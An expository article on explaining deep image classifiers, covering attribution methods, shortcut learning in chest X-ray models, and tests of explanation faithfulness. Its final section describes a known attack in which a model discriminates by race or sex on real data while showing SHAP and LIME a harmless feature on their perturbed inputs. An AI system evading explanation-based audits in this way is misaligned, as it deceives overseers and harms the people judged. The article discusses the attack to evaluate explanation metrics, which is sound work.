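# Robust and standardised explanations for deep networks in safety-relevant use

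## What an explanation of a deep network is and what can go wrong with it

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine learning that tries to show people why a trained model gave a particular answer. The need is greatest for deep networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights fitted to examples during training. The classic deep network for images is the convolutional neural network (CNN), which applies small learned filters across a picture, layer after layer. Early layers respond to edges, later ones to textures and parts of objects, and the last layer turns those responses into a score for each possible answer. An explainer is a procedure that takes such a model and an input and returns an explanation of the output. Most explainers are post-hoc, meaning they work on a finished model that was not designed to be interpretable.

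Explanations are needed in practice where a network's errors can hurt people. *A review of visualisation-as-explanation techniques for convolutional neural networks and their evaluation* (Mohamed, Sirlantzis and Howells, 2022) cites medicine, autonomous vehicles and assistive robots, where engineers must be able to trace a failure to its source and regulators may reject an accurate system if nobody can explain why it is accurate.

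### A pneumonia detector and the hospital it could recognise

Pneumonia detection from chest X-rays is a well-documented case of a network being accurate for the wrong reasons. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a CNN with about seven million weights to flag pneumonia. They had 158,323 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a patient-care network in Indiana. Their main measure was the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images reached 0.931 on new images from those two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

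The same network scored 0.931 on the pooled images, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. The pooled score can be higher than both because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images carried a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at NIH, so any model that recognises the hospital already gets much of the ranking right. Zech and colleagues found that a rule that ignored the image and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861.

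A second CNN, trained to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, correctly identified 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. Heatmaps of its evidence highlighted the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field to mark left and right. To test whether a pneumonia network would use the hospital to predict disease, the team built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each site, with overall pneumonia prevalence fixed at 5%. When prevalence was equal at the two sites, the AUC was 0.739 internally and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 internally but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

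This is good evidence that the pneumonia networks used the hospital of origin as a shortcut. It is weaker evidence about the token, because the token heatmaps came from the hospital classifier, which hardly needed the token. On average, 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, later found the same problem in COVID-19 detectors. They applied explainers to several systems and traced their output to confounding factors, which *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches* lists as side markers, annotations and image borders. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing on outside data is not enough to rule out shortcuts. For example, Zech and colleagues describe how a network trained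 to detect collapsed lung may instead learn to detect the chest tube that treats it. Tubes look much the same everywhere, so the network could pass an external test and still miss untreated patients in the emergency department. Detecting such shortcuts requires finding out what the network used, which is the purpose of an explainer.

### What goes into an explainer and what comes out

The visible inputs to an explanation method are the model, an image $x$ and a class. Together they determine a single number $f(x)$, normally the class score before it is converted into a probability. The usual output is an attribution map (or saliency map), a vector $\phi$ with one importance score $\phi_i$ for each pixel or region. The pneumonia network took images of 224 by 224 pixels, so a map with one score per pixel has 50,176 entries, which software displays over the X-ray as a heatmap.

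There are less visible inputs too, which software often fills with defaults. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, count five: what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference image $x'$ the explainer compares $x$ with, along what path it moves from one to the other, how it perturbs the input, and what quantity it conserves when it passes scores back through the network. No method needs all five, but every method needs some. Many aim at completeness, the requirement that the scores add up to the difference the explainer is accounting for:

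$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

### The main attribution methods

The oldest and cheapest method takes the **gradient** of the score with respect to each pixel,

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

often as an absolute value. It measures how much the score would move if pixel $i$ changed very slightly. That differs from how much the pixel contributed: where the score has levelled off, a decisive pixel can have a gradient near zero, a problem known as saturation.

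**Integrated gradients** deals with saturation by adding up gradients along a straight line from the reference image to the real one:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In practice, the integral is approximated by a sum over 20 to 300 steps. The method satisfies completeness because the total change along a path depends only on its endpoints. But the factor $(x_i - x_i')$ makes the scores depend heavily on the reference. With a black image, a common choice, any black pixel scores zero even if the network used it. Air appears black on a chest X-ray, so clear lung can be missing from the map.

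**Grad-CAM** works with the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. That layer holds a stack of small grids $A^k$, each recording where one learned feature occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the score over each grid's $Z$ positions to get a weight, adds up the weighted grids and discards negative values (the ReLU function):

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

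In the pneumonia network the grid is 7 by 7, so each cell corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels, and the smooth heatmap on the screen is an enlargement of 49 numbers. The averaging step can also produce maps that misrepresent the prediction. A variant called HiResCAM corrects this by omitting the averaging.

**Layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP) starts from the score and distributes it backwards so that each layer's total stays the same. A unit $i$ receives a share of the relevance $R_j$ of every unit $j$ above it, in proportion to what it fed into $j$:

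$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j, \qquad z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij},$$

where $x_i$ is the unit's activation and $w_{ij}$ the connecting weight. The fraction blows up when the denominator is near zero, so practitioners add a small constant $\varepsilon$, or boost the positive contributions, and often use different rules at different depths. The choice of rule is consequential. In a ReLU network without bias terms, the $\varepsilon$-rule applied throughout reduces to the gradient multiplied by the input.

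Masking methods need no access to the inside of the model. **Occlusion** covers a patch $p$ with a reference value and records the drop in the score, where $x_{\setminus p}$ is the image with the patch covered:

$$\phi_p = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus p}).$$

**RISE** covers many random parts at once. It draws $N$ random masks $z^{(n)}$, each of which leaves a given pixel visible with probability $q$, and credits each pixel with the average score of the images in which it was visible:

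$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{f\big(x_{z^{(n)}}\big)\, z_i^{(n)}}{q}.$$

**LIME** also runs the model on masked copies, but then fits a simple model $g$, normally a sparse linear one, to the results:

$$g^* = \arg\min_g \sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(x_z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g).$$

Here $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to copies close to the original, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. The coefficients of $g^*$ are the explanation. For images, the features are usually patches of similar pixels.

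**SHAP** borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a payoff among players. Treat the $d$ features as players, and let $v(S)$ be the model's score when only the features in $S$ are present. Then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

which is the average amount that feature $i$ adds when the features arrive in random order. It is the only rule that satisfies four conditions: the shares add up to the whole, interchangeable features get equal shares, a feature that never changes anything gets nothing, and the shares of combined games combine in the same way. An exact calculation needs $2^d$ evaluations, generally out of reach above about 20 features, so the common version, KernelSHAP, estimates the values by running LIME's regression without the penalty and with a particular set of weights.

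A toy version of the X-ray problem shows how much the results of these methods can differ. Suppose the score depends only on an opacity in the lung ($a$) and the metal token ($b$), each 1 if present and 0 if absent, and that either one alone raises the score to its maximum: $f(a,b) = \min(1, a+b)$. For an image with both, the formulas give the following.

| Method | Opacity | Token |
|---|---|---|
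| Gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion, one feature at a time | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, reference with neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients, reference with the token only | 0 | 0 |
| RISE, each feature visible half the time | 1 | 1 |
| LIME (equal weights, no penalty) and SHAP | 0.5 | 0.5 |

None of these numbers is a mistake. Occlusion gives the token zero because the opacity alone would have been enough, but a developer who relied on occlusion would leave the token in. A healthy image from the same hospital seems a sensible reference for integrated gradients, but using it hides the token completely. RISE would give even an irrelevant pixel 0.75, so its scores are meaningful only relative to one another.

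Real models show the same spread. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that we can learn about the model from such disagreement only when the methods share their hidden choices. That seems right, and it means a heatmap is nearly uninterpretable without its settings.

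Concept explanations describe a network's output in terms of properties that people can name, such as "fluid in the lung". The best-known kind uses examples with and without the concept to estimate a direction in the network's internal activations, then measures how the score changes as the activations move in that direction.

In models that are interpretable by design, the explanation is part of the computation. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts and then computes its answer only from them. A prototype network compares parts of the image with typical patches learned from the training set.

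### Faithfulness, stability and usefulness

People ask at least three things of an explanation, and they are easy to run together. Faithfulness is the degree to which it reflects what the model actually used. Stability is the degree to which it stays the same under small input changes that leave the prediction unchanged. A strict mathematical version, the Lipschitz condition, asks for a finite constant $L$ such that

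$$\|\phi(x_1) - \phi(x_2)\| \le L\,\|x_1 - x_2\|$$

for every pair of inputs. Usefulness is the degree to which the explanation helps a particular person do a particular task better, and no formula in the model and the image can capture it.

An explainer that returned the same outline of two lungs for every chest X-ray would be perfectly stable, with $L = 0$, but its output would contain no information about the network. The outline might still be useful if it prompted a tired radiologist to look again at the lungs. Some real methods have a similar flaw. Mohamed and colleagues report that some of the most visually appealing ones are unreliable and amount to simple edge detectors.

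The raw gradient has the opposite problem. It is exactly the local slope of the function the network computes, so in that narrow sense it cannot be unfaithful, but Sarpong and Commey note that in practice it fails the Lipschitz condition. Faint noise on the X-ray could move the bright spots from the token to a rib while the pneumonia score stays the same. Someone who wants to mislead can search for the change that moves the map most. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that users expect one explanation per prediction, so a map that shifts this easily casts doubt on all the explanations. However, an unstable map is not always the explainer's fault, because if the network itself relies on different pixels after a tiny change, a faithful explainer has to show it.

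Faithful and stable maps can still be useless. The hospital classifier drew on evidence from nearly three quarters of the image, so an accurate map would highlight most of it and give a reader nothing to act on. Some shortcuts also have no location in the image. Mount Sinai's emergency department used scanners from a different manufacturer than the wards, and the archive stored their images with the colours inverted. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they went through the images by hand.

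An explanation map can look right and still omit something important, which is dangerous in a hospital. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* applied two explainers to the same network's correct detections. Grad-CAM consistently highlighted clinically sensible regions, often the lower lungs and the margins of the heart. The pixel-level gradient highlighted similar regions, but also monitor wires, breathing tubes and annotations on the film. The study calls this only a possible reliance on shortcuts, since a bright wire in a gradient map does not prove that the wire changed the diagnosis. But a radiologist who saw only the Grad-CAM map would have had no reason to suspect it. Nguyen, Pham and Vo (2025), in *xAI-CV*, describe a study of collapsed lung in which physicians rated attention-based maps above Grad-CAM. Such ratings can't show which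 regions the network used, because they measure only whether a map fits clinical expectations.

### Four people who need different things

How useful an explanation is depends on the user. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett, 2025) separates researchers and developers from end users, but this division is too coarse for a pneumonia detector.

The developer has the weights, the training data and time. She wants to find the token and the inverted scans before the next training run, so she can tolerate noisy pixel-level maps and many false alarms. The safety assessor has to decide whether a finished model may go into service. A heatmap of one patient helps him little, especially if the developer chose the patient. He needs a rate, such as how often removing the token changes the output across a thousand films, measured by a procedure that he can repeat and that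 the supplier cannot easily manipulate.

The operator is the radiologist, who has a film on the screen and perhaps a minute to decide whether to overrule the model. Nguyen and colleagues argue that an explanation should therefore show when the model is uncertain and help a doctor locate the cause of an error. They criticise most studies for explaining only correct predictions, the cases where she needs an explanation least. The affected person is the patient, who may never see the software and probably cannot read an X-ray, so a heatmap does little for him. He can use an explanation in words of which finding influenced the model's output, with enough detail for him to dispute it.

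These needs conflict, because smoothing a map so the radiologist can read it at a glance may blur away the small bright corner the developer was looking for.

### Two meanings of "standardised"

When researchers ask for standardised explanations, they often mean a procedure that gives the same result in any laboratory. *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability* (2023) states that, for concept methods, the same CNN, concept definitions and probing data should produce similar concept representations. For attribution maps, the equivalent is to fix and publish the hidden choices, and Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for this.

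To a compliance officer, "standardised" means following a technical standard published by a recognised body, such as ISO/IEC TS 6254 on the explainability of AI systems. Such a standard may settle vocabulary and documentation without specifying the reference image, so two hospitals could both conform and still produce different maps of the same film. A laboratory can also have a perfectly repeatable procedure that no standards body has looked at.

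### Where the research agenda comes from, and whether it is still about CNNs

Since the early 2020s, surveys have repeatedly called for explanations that withstand small changes, common procedures for concepts and evaluation, and a workable balance between explainability, accuracy and computational efficiency. In *Explainable Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ibrahim and Shafiq (2023) named robust models, unified evaluation criteria and interpretations with semantic descriptions among the challenges for CNNs. Nguyen and colleagues list fidelity, stability and the lack of common metrics, as well as the human labour of defining concepts and the fact that a concept bottleneck can reduce accuracy. Aysel and colleagues write that current methods struggle to balance fidelity, interpretability and computational efficiency, and that concept methods lack standard metrics and benchmark datasets.

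Agreement between surveys is modest evidence, since they draw on much of the same literature. The meaning of "robust" also shifts between them. It can mean that a model's prediction stays the same when the input changes slightly, or that the explanation map does, and a network can have robust predictions without robust explanations.

The agenda developed around CNNs, which Mohamed and colleagues in 2022 still called the most adopted architecture for image classification. Aysel and colleagues also built their 2025 review around CNNs and left transformers for later work. Vision transformers, now common, cut an image into patches and compute for each image how much each patch should draw on every other patch, a weighting called attention. Occlusion, RISE, LIME and SHAP still work on these models because they need only the model's output, and the gradient methods still work because they need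 only a differentiable score. Grad-CAM is harder to transfer because it depends on spatial convolution layers, which a vision transformer lacks, and LRP needs new rules for the attention steps.

Attention looks like a ready-made replacement. A method called attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices $A^{(\ell)}$ of successive layers, each averaged with the identity matrix $I$, to estimate how much each patch influenced the result:

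$$\prod_{\ell} \tfrac{1}{2}\big(A^{(\ell)} + I\big).$$

Quite different attention patterns can yield the same prediction, so the pattern alone does not identify what the model used. Later methods combine attention with gradients or propagate relevance through the whole network. Faithfulness is therefore still a problem in attention-based networks, although measurements made on CNNs do not automatically transfer to them.

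Vision-language models reduce the manual labelling that concept-based explanations need. CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, can score how well a phrase fits a picture, so a developer can type a list of concepts instead of paying radiologists to label thousands of films. This removes much of the cost that Nguyen and colleagues complain about. But CLIP's score for "fluid in the lung" may not track whether the lung contains fluid, and two laboratories that phrase the concept differently may well get different explanations of the same network.

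## Checking that an explanation reflects the model

Testers can't directly observe which pixels a network used, so they check an explanation map's faithfulness indirectly. They change something that a faithful map has to depend on, such as the network's weights or the pixels themselves, and see whether the map or the prediction changes too. Some of these checks take minutes, while others require retraining the network dozens of times. It is sensible to start with the quick checks because they can be enough to rule out an explainer.

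### Scrambling the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes the check that takes the least work. The tester replaces the trained weights with random numbers and computes the heatmap again. If the heatmap looks the same as before, it can't depend on anything the network learned.

Adebayo and colleagues scrambled networks one block at a time from the top layer down, and in a separate experiment scrambled single layers. Their models included Inception v3, a CNN trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They compared maps using the rank correlation between pixel scores, with and without the minus signs, and two measures of visual resemblance. One of these, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares two maps patch by patch.

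The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their outputs changed along with the weights. Guided backpropagation failed because its pictures stayed the same however much of the network was destroyed. It computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the backward pass, which makes the pictures crisp and attractive. Guided Grad-CAM, the product of Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, also failed.

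With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of the network were scrambled, and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were scrambled. The method multiplies by the input, so part of the photograph remains visible whatever the weights are. A tester who displays only absolute values would not notice that the signs have become meaningless.

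In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly permuted labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. The networks' accuracy on new images was no better than guessing. A map that is the same for such a network and for one trained on the correct labels can't explain anything about how images relate to diagnoses. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence in a network trained on permuted labels.

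Both tests were meant as a minimum requirement, but people soon began to rank explainers by them, with a lower similarity counting as better. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, explain why this goes wrong. One factor in the SSIM between maps $A$ and $B$ is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two maps of independent random noise have zero covariance, so the factor is close to zero. An explainer that returned fresh noise for every network would therefore get a nearly perfect score. The raw gradient is noisy, which probably accounts for part of its success.

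Even a good map may change only partly when layers are scrambled. The network can be written as $f(x) = g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the lower part that the tester has not reached and $g$ is the scrambled top. If $\phi$ does not respond to the surface of a lake, no $g$ can respond to it, and a faithful map has to leave the lake blank before and after scrambling. Binder and colleagues saw this when they scrambled the upper layers of a CNN called VGG-16 and explained it with LRP. In ResNet-34, a CNN with connections that bypass some layers, scrambling a single layer sometimes left the class scores strongly correlated with the old ones, so a map that changed completely would be wrong in those cases.

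The choice of images matters too. If a photo contains one object, a trained network and a random one may both produce maps of that object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) avoids this by using images with several objects and two networks, one trained to name the digit and the other to name the shape, so that their correct maps differ. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version of the test.

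Hedström et al. (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, proposed two repairs. Their "smooth" test averages out noise by sampling. Their "efficient" test drops the similarity measure and instead checks whether the map becomes more complex, in effect more disordered, once all the weights are random. They report that both are more reliable, and developed them further in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). Even a repaired test can show only that a map depends on the weights, not that the map is right.

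### Deleting and inserting pixels

The usual next step is to keep the network intact and alter the image. In a deletion test, the tester blanks out pixels from most to least important according to the heatmap and records the network's confidence, which should collapse early if the map is good. In an insertion test, the tester starts with a blank image and restores pixels in the same order, so a good map should lead to an early rise in confidence.

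Suppose the pneumonia network is 90% confident about a film, and the tester blanks out the film in five steps, 20% at a time. The invented figures below compare blanking in the heatmap's order with blanking in a random order.

| Share of image blanked | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, heatmap order | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Confidence, random order | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.10 |

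Joining the points with straight lines gives the area under the curve, in which the two end values count half:

$$0.2 \times \left(\tfrac{0.90}{2} + 0.60 + 0.35 + 0.20 + 0.12 + \tfrac{0.10}{2}\right) = 0.354.$$

The random order gives 0.544. Lower is better for deletion, so the heatmap beats chance on this film.

Conventions for this calculation differ. Nguyen and colleagues calculate the score as the plain average of the confidences after each step, which leaves out the starting value and gives 0.274 for the same curve. They also describe the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), the average drop from the starting confidence, for which higher is better. Here it is $0.90 - 0.274 = 0.626$. The same heatmap could therefore be reported as scoring 0.354, 0.274 or 0.626, depending on the convention.

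*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, lists further choices that affect the outcome: how large the deleted pieces are, what replaces them, and whether the tester tracks confidence in the predicted class or the true one. The last choice makes no difference on films that the network classifies correctly. When the network misses a pneumonia, tracking the predicted class tests the evidence for the wrong answer, "healthy", while tracking the true class tests the evidence for pneumonia that did not change the network's prediction.

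### The trouble with blank pixels

An X-ray with 40% of its area blacked out is unlike anything in the training set. If the network's confidence falls, the tester can't tell whether the cause is the missing evidence or the unfamiliar image. Black is a particularly bad filler for chest X-rays because a black patch over an opacity could look like healthy lung, or like air outside a collapsed lung.

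Hooker and colleagues responded with a benchmark called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The tester computes heatmaps for the whole dataset, blanks the top-ranked share of pixels in every training and test image, and trains a new network on the altered images. The new network has seen blank areas during training, so a fall in accuracy has to come from lost information. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, several attribution methods did about as badly as random rankings.

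ROAR takes a lot of computation, since testing ten explainers at five removal levels requires 50 training runs, before any repeats. It also tests retrained networks rather than the one used in the hospital. In the toy model from the first section, either a lung opacity or a metal token is enough for a diagnosis. If a map correctly marks the token and the tester removes it, the retrained network can learn to rely on the opacity, so accuracy hardly drops. ROAR would then give a correct explanation a poor score. The shape of the blanked area can also carry information. If an explainer tends to cut lung-shaped holes in pneumonia films, the retrained network can diagnose pneumonia from the holes.

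A later method, ROAD ("remove and debias"), skips the retraining and improves the filler. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, calculated for all missing pixels together, and adds a little noise so the patch does not look unnaturally smooth. This takes much less computation and tests the actual network. It works well for a small token against a plain background, but if the map marks half a lung, the filler is still blurry enough for a radiologist to spot at once.

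### Tests with a known answer

Some tests avoid the problem by using images where the tester already knows where the evidence is. The simplest is the pointing game, which counts how often the brightest pixel of the map falls inside a box a person has drawn around the object. It works only if the network uses the object. If the network relied on the metal token instead, a map that always highlighted the lungs would score well even though a correct map would miss the box every time.

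The grid pointing game gives the tester more control. She takes images that the network classifies confidently, each from a different class, and tiles them into a grid. She then requests the map for the class $c$ of one cell and calculates the share of positive attribution that falls in that cell:

$$L_c = \frac{\sum_{p \in \text{cell}(c)} \max(\phi_p, 0)}{\sum_{p \in \text{grid}} \max(\phi_p, 0)}.$$

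Suppose the positive scores in a two-by-two grid add up to 6 in the correct cell and 1, 2 and 1 in the others. Then $L_c = 6/10 = 0.6$. A natural baseline is a map with the same value everywhere, which scores 0.25 in this grid and 0.11 in a three-by-three grid. A certified version of the score exists for maps that come with a mathematical guarantee.

However, the tester can't always be sure which cell the map should highlight. If a tester tiles one pneumonia film with three healthy ones, and a healthy film from Mount Sinai carries the token, the token may well raise the pneumonia score. A faithful map would then highlight the healthy film and lose points for it. A grid of four films is also an unfamiliar kind of image for the model.

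Synthetic data lets the tester control what evidence each image contains. FunnyBirds, a dataset from 2023, consists of computer-drawn birds assembled from parts such as beaks, wings and feet. The software can redraw a bird without its beak and leave no blank patch. The training images include birds with missing parts, so such images are not new to the network. The tester can then compare how much the score drops when each part is removed with how much importance the explanation map gives that part. *XAI-Units* (2025) goes further by pairing datasets with models whose internal workings are known in advance, with separate tests for behaviours such as two features cancelling each other out.

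Synthetic tests are limited by how much they differ from real cases. An explainer that finds beaks on cartoon birds may still miss a faint opacity on an X-ray. A reasonable compromise is to add a marker that predicts the label to real X-rays, train a copy of the network on them, and check that removing the marker changes the output. If it does, an explainer that misses the marker has failed.

### Do the scores agree on a ranking?

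*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 15 explainers on ResNet50, a CNN trained on ImageNet, using over 2,000 images. It repeats the deletion test with different fillers for the deleted pixels, such as noise, a single colour, local averages and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the explainers changed substantially with the filler, and it was just as unstable for a vision transformer. Anyone who wants a particular explainer to rank highly can therefore look for a filler that favours it.

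The filler value that replaces a deleted pixel can change which pixel ranks as most important, even in a model with two pixels and no hidden layers. Let $f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2$, with $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.9$. If the filler is black (0), deleting the first pixel lowers the score by 1.2 and deleting the second lowers it by 0.9, so a good map should rank the first pixel higher. If the filler is mid-grey (0.5), the drops are 0.2 and 0.4, and the order reverses. For linear models, Picard and colleagues prove that a black filler makes integrated gradients, occlusion, RISE and gradient-times-input optimal for deletion, while added uniform noise makes the plain gradient and its smoothed version optimal.

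Insertion rankings were much steadier than deletion rankings across 11 fillers, but this is because insertion accumulated 80% of its score while the images were still highly unfamiliar to the network. Picard and colleagues measured unfamiliarity as the distance, in the network's internal activations, between each partly restored image and the nearest familiar one. An insertion test starts with only filler, so an explainer can score well by restoring whatever makes the picture look normal fastest. Deletion accumulated 80% of its score on images that were still familiar to the network, so strange images alone can't explain its instability.

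None of the usual fillers removed information without also producing odd images, and for most of them the network made a confident prediction from an image of pure filler. The team proposes a filler optimised so that the network's second-to-last layer shows no activity. By their measures, it improves the trade-off between removing information and avoiding odd images, but each network needs its own filler, which makes networks harder to compare.

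Many researchers now average over several fillers. *Learn to Rank* (2026), for example, averages its main scores over black, mean-coloured and blurred fillers and adds ROAD as a further check. This is better than using one filler, but the average hides disagreement between fillers that a reader needs to see. Printing each filler's ranking separately would be more informative.

Faithfulness metrics also rank explainers differently. *DocXEval* (2026) compared the rankings that these metrics gave to explainers of models that read documents. AOPC and four other metrics produced very similar rankings. Sensitivity-n correlated with those five at about 0.5 to 0.65. Infidelity, which compares the map's predictions with the actual effect of random perturbations, did not correlate with the other metrics at all. Neither did monotonicity, which checks whether adding features in order of importance steadily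 improves the prediction. These results for document models may not carry over to chest X-rays. For image models, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, reports that ROAR, ROAD, insertion and deletion produce different rankings.

Fake-CAM, a deliberately absurd explainer that marks almost the whole image as important, can beat state-of-the-art methods on existing metrics, according to the survey. One popular metric keeps only what the map highlights and measures how far the model's confidence drops. A map that highlights nearly everything causes almost no drop, so it scores well. It is therefore worth including a few deliberately poor explainers in any comparison, such as random scores, an edge detector and a map that is bright everywhere, because if one of them does well, the metric is at fault.

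Software has made these metrics easy to compute. Quantus, an open-source Python library, offers more than 30 metrics for faithfulness, randomisation, localisation, complexity and stability, and OpenXAI does similar work for tabular data. Laboratories no longer each have to write their own code, which removes one source of disagreement. But users still choose the filler and the size of the deleted patches, so a reader can't repeat a test knowing only that it used Quantus. Computing demands also limit how much people check. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) measured faithfulness on 1,000 images but randomisation and robustness on only 100, because those metrics took too much computing.

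### What no complete and linear method can guarantee

Integrated gradients and SHAP are popular partly because they satisfy mathematical axioms, but these guarantees may not settle which explainer to trust. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that two of the axioms are no help with questions that people commonly use the methods to answer.

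The axioms are completeness (the adding-up rule from the first section) and linearity. Linearity applies to models that are sums of separate functions, one for each feature. It requires each feature to get the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

The theorem concerns what happens to the output when one feature moves within a small range around its present value. A user sees the attributions and has to decide between two possibilities, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls. Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a statistical test. Its specificity is the chance of correctly keeping the first possibility and its sensitivity the chance of correctly switching to the second, each taken for the worst model in the class. For complete and linear methods,

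$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1,$$

and a user who ignored the explanation and tossed a coin would already reach 1.

Suppose a model $f$ has a single feature, with reference 0 and input 1, and that $f(0) = 0$ and $f(1) = 1$. Completeness then forces the attribution to be 1, whatever $f$ does in between. The straight line $f(t) = t$ is rising at the input. Another function could climb to 1.2 at $t = 0.8$ and then fall with slope $-1$, reaching 1 at the input. Both get an attribution of 1, but raising the feature above 1 increases the output of the first and lowers the output of the second. Similarly, a feature with an attribution of zero can have a strong effect. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because a model can be a sum of such functions, one for each feature.

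The proof assumes that the reference has some weight outside the small range around the input, as a black image normally does. It also assumes that the class of models is flexible enough for a model's behaviour outside that range to cancel out whatever happens inside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this second assumption because they can reproduce any piecewise linear function. Linear models don't meet it, and most attribution methods give the right answer for them.

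The result is narrower than Sarpong and Commey suggest when they describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. The theorem doesn't apply to the gradient, for instance, because the gradient is not complete. The gradient gives $+1$ and $-1$ for the two functions above, which is correct for tiny changes but is no guide to a large change such as removing the token. A method can therefore be unreliable even if the theorem doesn't apply to it.

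The theorem is about the worst model in a class, and the methods may work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues partly answer this objection by showing that the methods also fail on average over a family of random polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets, some with images. SHAP's axioms are therefore no evidence that it succeeds on any given pneumonia detector, though these results don't prove that it fails there.

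They propose deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model many times. One of their examples is testing whether a network uses a watermark on an X-ray. For the metal token, the assessor could take 1,000 films, replace the token with the surrounding background, and count how often the diagnosis changes. If it changes on 12% of them, the margin of error is about two percentage points. This test needs no heatmap, and because the token is small, the filler is much less of a problem than when half the image is removed. But somebody has to suspect the token first, so heatmaps can still be useful for finding things to test.

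### Scoring explanations without a ground truth

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, try to evaluate explanations without artificial inputs or human-drawn answers. They argue that an evaluation should allow explanations to differ between data points and between models, and should ignore how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs. Metrics that compare maps with a fixed correct answer don't allow for these differences, and perturbation metrics depend on the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs. They also show that perturbation metrics are partly circular, because for any such metric one can define an explainer that minimises it exactly. With squared error and random Gaussian perturbations, that explainer is a form of LIME.

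Their alternative, AXE, scores an explanation by how well its top features predict the model's output. For each data point, the tester

1. takes the $n$ features that the explanation ranks highest;
2. finds the $k$ nearest data points, using only those features;
3. predicts the model's output for the point from its outputs for these neighbours;
4. checks whether the prediction is right.

The score is the share of correct predictions over the dataset. Suppose a model uses feature 1 and ignores feature 2. Neighbours that are similar in feature 1 get the same output, so an explanation that names feature 1 scores close to 1. Neighbours that are similar only in feature 2 get mixed outputs, so an explanation that names feature 2 scores about 0.5.

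The main experiment used a known attack on SHAP and LIME. The attacker builds a model that decides by race or sex on real data but relies on a harmless feature for the artificial points that these explainers generate, so they report the harmless feature instead. Rawal and colleagues constructed true and false explanations by hand for ten such cases in lending and criminal justice. AXE scored the true explanation higher in all ten. A metric based on perturbing the important features failed in three cases, and one based on perturbing the unimportant features failed in seven. This is a real advantage over those metrics, but the test favours AXE because these models decide by a single feature on real data, and such a feature will predict the output well.

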